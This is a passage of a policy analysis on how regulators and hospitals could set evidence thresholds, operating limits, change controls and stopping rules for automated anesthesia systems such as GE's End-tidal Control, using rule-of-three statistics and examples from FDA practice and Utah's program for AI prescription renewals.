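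GE Healthcare advertises End-tidal Control as "as clinically safe as manual fresh gas control," citing a trial in which adverse events occurred in 34 of 104 patients with the software and 41 of 116 without it. Investigators attributed none of these events to the software. The trial supports the claim for common events such as low blood pressure, but it was much too small to support it for awareness during anesthesia or death. By the rule of three, a harm that never appeared in 104 patients could still affect as many as 1 in 35.

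The approval also covers more patients and procedures than the trial did. The trial excluded emergency surgery, pregnant patients, heart bypass, open-chest surgery and anyone sicker than grade 3 (severe systemic disease) on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale. The FDA approved the software for adults generally, with no known contraindications. This is defensible for a supervised device that uses the same gases as manual care and lets the clinician set every target. The product had also been in use abroad since 2010 and was on sale in 101 countries. A regulator would have much less reason to approve such broad use if no clinician were there to notice that a patient was unlike those in the trial.

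#### Safe, transparent and less work

In an editorial on closed loops in anesthesia, Kuck and Johnson proposed that such a system should be safe, transparent to its user and able to reduce the user's workload. End-tidal Control does fairly well on transparency, because its screen shows the target, the measured concentration and what the machine is delivering. But in a questionnaire from the feasibility study, clinicians reported understanding and reacting to its alarms in only 13 of 15 cases. The FDA didn't use that questionnaire to judge whether people could use the device safely. The other two cases would be troubling if they reflected real confusion, since the clinician is the fallback.

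Results on workload are mixed. FDA's *Et Control*, a short public description of the product, lists reduced workload among its benefits, but clinicians in the feasibility study changed the settings an average of 26 times per case both with and without the software. The two findings are compatible because the FDA refers to the work needed to keep gas flow low, and the manual group used more gas. Clinicians also rated the software easier in 11 of 15 cases. A hospital that wanted to cite reduced workload to justify having one anesthesiologist cover more patients would need to measure attention as well as setting changes.

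### When a simulated patient counts as evidence

Tests on simulated patients can reveal bad controllers before a person is at risk, but a regulator has to know how far to trust the simulation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set out the usual method for judging this in its V&V 40 standard, and the FDA recommends a similar approach for medical devices. Engineers first state the question the simulation will answer and how much the decision will depend on it. The evidence for the simulation has to be stronger when the decision depends more on it, or when an error would cause more harm.

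A company might use a model to check whether its propofol controller ever raises the calculated brain concentration above 8 micrograms per milliliter after an electrode comes loose. A rough model may be enough for fixing the software before a closely supervised trial, but the model needs to be very good if the company will use the result to justify leaving the patient without an anesthesiologist.

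Verification checks that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. For example, at a constant blood concentration, the simulated brain concentration should rise as the ke0 formula predicts. Validation checks whether the equations describe real people. The company would predict the BIS of patients whose records it had not used to build the model, then compare the predictions with their actual BIS readings.

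The model must reproduce how much patients differ, but it doesn't have to predict each patient exactly. Suppose it gives a 95 percent range for one BIS reading from each of 200 new patients. If about 190 readings fall inside their ranges, the simulated variation is realistic. If only 160 do, real patients vary more than simulated ones, and the simulation will make the controller look safer than it is.

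The patients used for validation should also resemble those in the operating envelope. A model tested on healthy adults may be inaccurate for a frail 85-year-old. If the company used the same model to design the controller, good results partly reflect the controller's fit to that model. Testing the controller on a model built by another team would provide stronger evidence.

*Medical world models in healthcare*, a review by Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), covers models that learn from data how patients change over time and, in some cases, how they respond to treatment. A model can forecast outcomes under usual care without being able to compare treatments. A program might therefore predict the BIS well under anesthesiologists' dosing but badly under a controller's. Fan and colleagues warn that generated patient histories can look plausible without being clinically valid. Only 14 studies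 met their strict definition of a medical world model, and they describe most current work as retrospective, task-specific or preclinical. Such a model could help developers search for failures now, but it would need much stronger validation to replace tests in people.

### From reporting results to setting a pass mark

DECIDE-AI (Vasey et al., 2022) is a reporting checklist for small-scale studies in which AI decision support first influences real care. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should report which version of the software they used, whether they changed it during the study, how often users agreed with it, what errors occurred and how easily people learned to use it. This would make studies of anesthesia advisory systems much easier to compare. But researchers can report every item and still find that the software is dangerous, so a hospital also needs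 to define the results the software must achieve before it moves to the next stage.

In Utah's program for AI prescription renewals, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, Axios reported. If all 250 were free of serious errors, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of serious errors at 3/250, or 1.2 percent (about 1 in 83).

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing none in 250 cases |
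|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% |

Requiring 250 cases without a serious error would therefore usually catch software that makes one in every 100 cases, but would usually miss software that makes one in every 1,000. That may be reasonable for renewing a familiar drug, because a pharmacist can still question the prescription and the patient usually has time to stop taking it. For anesthesia it would be very weak evidence, since 250 clean cases can't rule out an error rate of 1 in 83 with 95% confidence, and that is about 770 times the Australian rate of anesthesia-related death.

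The real reviews in Utah also produced disagreements, at a rate equivalent to about 22 in every 250 recommended renewals. Someone has to decide how many of those would have been dangerous and how many are acceptable, because a criterion needs that limit as well as a number of cases to review.

Utah's separate count for each drug class is worth adopting in anesthesia. A regulator could refuse to count a controller's propofol cases toward approval for ciprofol, or its cases in healthy adults toward approval for use in frail adults.

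#### The plans at Massachusetts General Hospital

A group led by Julian Goldman at Massachusetts General Hospital wants to develop shared tests for automated intravenous anesthesia. No such anesthesia product was available in the United States when MD PnP, his research program on connecting medical devices, wrote its *Draft Charter for the Collaborative Community on Smart and Autonomous Medical Systems* (2024). The charter attributes this to regulatory uncertainty and a lack of agreement on how to argue that a system is safe and how to test its protections. Most infusion pumps also gave other devices little or no way to control them.

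The group plans to produce a common list of risks, model safety cases, requirements for recording data, and tests of failures, fallback modes and poor communication between devices. Goldman (2024) reports in *A Collaborative Community to Advance the Development and Adoption of Smart and Autonomous Medical Systems* that the FDA formally joined on April 30, 2024. With shared tests, a regulator could disconnect the same cable from two competing controllers and compare the results. However, the charter doesn't require advisory use first or set an error rate at which a system should advance.

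### What each transition still lacks

These rules, standards and precedents leave many of the necessary criteria missing.

| | Into advisory use | Into supervised closed-loop delivery | Into autonomous delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | Partly sourced: DECIDE-AI lists what to report. Pass mark missing | Partly sourced: End-tidal Control had bench tests and a randomized trial. Limit on rare harm missing | Missing |
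| Who judges it | Sourced: FDA or notified body, if the software reads a monitor | Sourced: FDA or notified body | Partly sourced: the same bodies judge the device. Authority to remove the clinician missing |
| Operating envelope | Partly sourced: the maker states the intended use. Rule for widening it missing | Sourced: the FDA asks for patients, settings, contraindications and entrance criteria | Partly sourced: Sedasys had limits for supervised light sedation. Limits without a clinician missing |
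| Stopping rule | Missing | Partly sourced: End-tidal Control's trial had planned safety reviews. Rule for routine use missing | Missing |

Even if the FDA approved an autonomous device, American monitoring standards would still require a qualified person in the room throughout a general anesthetic. Removing the clinician would therefore also require the anesthesiologists' professional body to change that standard.

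A system's sensor can limit its operating envelope. In the opioid trial by Hureau and colleagues, the controller relied on variations in heart rate, so it made sense to exclude people with pacemakers or irregular heart rhythms. The team also had an engineer present in case the software malfunctioned. An ordinary hospital wouldn't have one, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a further group of patients to be treated without an engineer present before allowing routine use.

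The evidence missing for the move to autonomous delivery is mainly about rescues, in which a clinician has to take over from the system. According to Innolitics, the FDA already requires the maker of a surgical system that links a robot to the operating table to report injuries caused by the device and how often surgeons convert to another method of operating. An anesthesia regulator could similarly require makers to report how often clinicians switch to manual control, and have independent reviewers judge which switches were necessary.

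A trial in light sedation could then test the controller under conditions close to autonomy. The anesthesiologist would stay beside the patient but intervene only at preset limits, such as 20 seconds without a breath or blood oxygen below 92 percent. Until then, staff would not press loose electrodes back on or lift the patient's jaw. Every intervention would count as a failure of the controller, even if the patient was unharmed. Because the limits would be reached before injury, the trial would expose patients to little more risk than supervised use, and its results would include the problems that staff normally prevent. The same trial wouldn't be ethical in general anesthesia, where a missed sign could leave a paralyzed patient awake.

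### Keeping an approval valid

A system can pass every test and later become less safe because its software, its equipment or its patients have changed.

#### Software and equipment

The FDA's approval letter for End-tidal Control allows GE HealthCare to sell it only under stated conditions. The FDA requires periodic reports on devices with premarket approval, and federal rules in the eCFR require those reports to identify certain changes to the device. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Annual Reports for Approved Premarket Approval Applications* (2014) explains that for some changes an entry in the annual report is not enough, and the maker must send the FDA a supplement to the original application or a notice 30 days ahead.

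This slows down improvements to software, so Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it plans, how it will test them and what results it will accept. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application. The maker of a propofol controller might get permission to adjust its filter for electrical noise if the new version keeps every one of 10,000 validated simulated patients within the same concentration limits as the old one. The FDA expects such changes to stay within the device's intended use, so a maker should not use a plan to turn a supervised controller into an autonomous one. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for End-tidal Control lists no authorized plan.

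A change in another company's product can also affect the system. If an update to the BIS monitor raised its readings by 5 points, the controller would give more propofol even though its own software had not changed. The FDA recommends that manufacturers set up a way to detect changes in other companies' components, or in the drug itself, and check whether the device still meets its specifications.

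#### Wider use and drift

Patients can change too. Suppose a controller causes serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 robust patients and 10 of every 1,000 frail ones. If 5 percent of its patients are frail, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per 1,000.

If the hospital comes to trust the controller and starts using it for sicker people, so that 30 percent of patients are frail, the rate rises to 3.7 per 1,000 even though the software is as good as before. A hospital that tracks only average time in target can easily miss this drift, because the average might barely move. It could detect the drift by comparing each month's patients with those in the original trial by age, health and type of operation, and by reporting rescues separately for frail patients.

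Clinical habits can also change. If anesthesiologists begin to give more opioid, patients will need less propofol than those on whom the company tuned its controller, and the same gains may produce larger swings.

#### Incident reports

In the United States, a maker that learns of a malfunction must report it if a recurrence would probably cause death or serious injury, even if nobody has been hurt (FDA, 2024). Hospitals need to report only deaths, to both the agency and the maker, and serious injuries, to the maker (FDA, *Medical Device Reporting*).

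This reporting arrangement can miss the events that matter most for a decision about autonomy. If a controller keeps pumping propofol into the bedsheets and the anesthesiologist rescues the patient in time, the hospital has no death or injury to report. The maker would have to report the malfunction if it knew about it, but it may never find out. A controller that gives too much propofol after ketamine may not seem to have malfunctioned at all, since it responded to the BIS as its designers intended. Sending the device's logs automatically to the maker and an independent registry would catch many of these events.

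### Returning to a lower stage

American regulators have strong powers over a device that proves dangerous, but these mostly allow them to monitor the device or remove it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lets them require surveillance when a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. They can withdraw approval for breaking a requirement imposed after approval, and FDA's *Medical Device Recall Authority* (2021) describes the agency's power to order a recall. These powers include no standard procedure for moving a system from autonomous delivery back to supervised use, which would often be the better response.

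A hospital could write its own procedure. It should return a system to the previous stage until someone has investigated if any of the following happens:

- The maker changes the dosing software or the sensor's software outside an approved plan.
- Staff use the system outside its operating envelope more than rarely.
- The logs stop recording doses, faults or overrides.
- The promised fallback is unavailable, for example because the nearest anesthesiologist is covering too many rooms.
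- Necessary rescues exceed a limit set in advance.

The last condition needs a numerical threshold. Suppose a hospital accepts 5 necessary rescues per 1,000 operations, so it expects one in the first 200. It wants to pause quickly if the controller's true rate is five times that, but it doesn't want to halt an acceptable controller because of a few rescues that cluster by chance.

| Pause within the first 200 operations after | Chance of pausing an acceptable controller | Chance of pausing one five times worse |
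|---|---|---|
| 3 necessary rescues | 8% | 88% |
| 4 necessary rescues | 2% | 73% |

A limit of three is probably better when the lower stage is safe and readily available, because a mistaken pause takes up only some staff time. A hospital that would have to cancel operations during a pause might choose four. One death or case of awareness that the controller plausibly caused should be enough to trigger a pause.

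If a software fault is the reason for returning to an earlier stage, every hospital running that version should do so together, whereas a shortage of anesthesiologists affects only the hospital that has it. Where possible, the change should take effect between patients, because a sudden switch to manual control during an operation is itself dangerous.

Moving back to an earlier stage works only if clinicians have kept up their manual dosing skills, so regular practice should be a condition for advancing.

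### Commercial pressure on the criteria

Savings appear as soon as a hospital installs a system and are easy to count, while rare injuries take years to show up. When GE Healthcare (2022) announced the approval of End-tidal Control, it emphasized lower costs and greenhouse gas emissions and fewer manual adjustments. The ASA had supported this kind of device partly because it wastes less anesthetic. These benefits are real, but they don't justify accepting weaker evidence of safety.

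Narrow limits can also make a product fail commercially, as the makers of Sedasys found when clinics could use it only on their healthiest patients. A company in that position has a strong reason to seek wider operating limits or a more distant fallback before the evidence supports them. It can also make a test easier without appearing to lower the standard, by choosing a weak comparison group, a generous margin or a measure that favors its machine.

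Repeated attempts are another way around a threshold. Software with a serious error in 1 case in 100 has an 8 percent chance of getting through 250 cases without one. If its maker can change a minor setting and try again, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.08)⁵ = 0.34.

A regulator should therefore count the failed attempts too, unless the maker shows that it found and fixed the cause.

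Industry's involvement in writing criteria isn't always harmful. FDAnews' *Devicemakers Call for Changes in FDA Guidance on Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Systems* reports that manufacturers asked the FDA to consider broadening its draft guidance. Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that the final version included changes they had requested, such as more device examples and more risks for makers to consider. The Massachusetts General group also includes manufacturers, and its charter calls for a two-thirds majority on major decisions. Engineers who build pumps know how pumps fail, and that knowledge will improve the tests, but people with no stake in the products should set the pass marks.

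Those pass marks should be public before a trial starts, and an independent board should be able to stop it, as in the End-tidal Control trial. Hospitals should also keep enough anesthesiologists to return to supervised use, even when cutting staff would save money, until the system has a long record of working without them. A hospital that dismisses half its anesthesiologists when a system becomes autonomous can't return to supervised use the following month, even if its stopping rule requires it.
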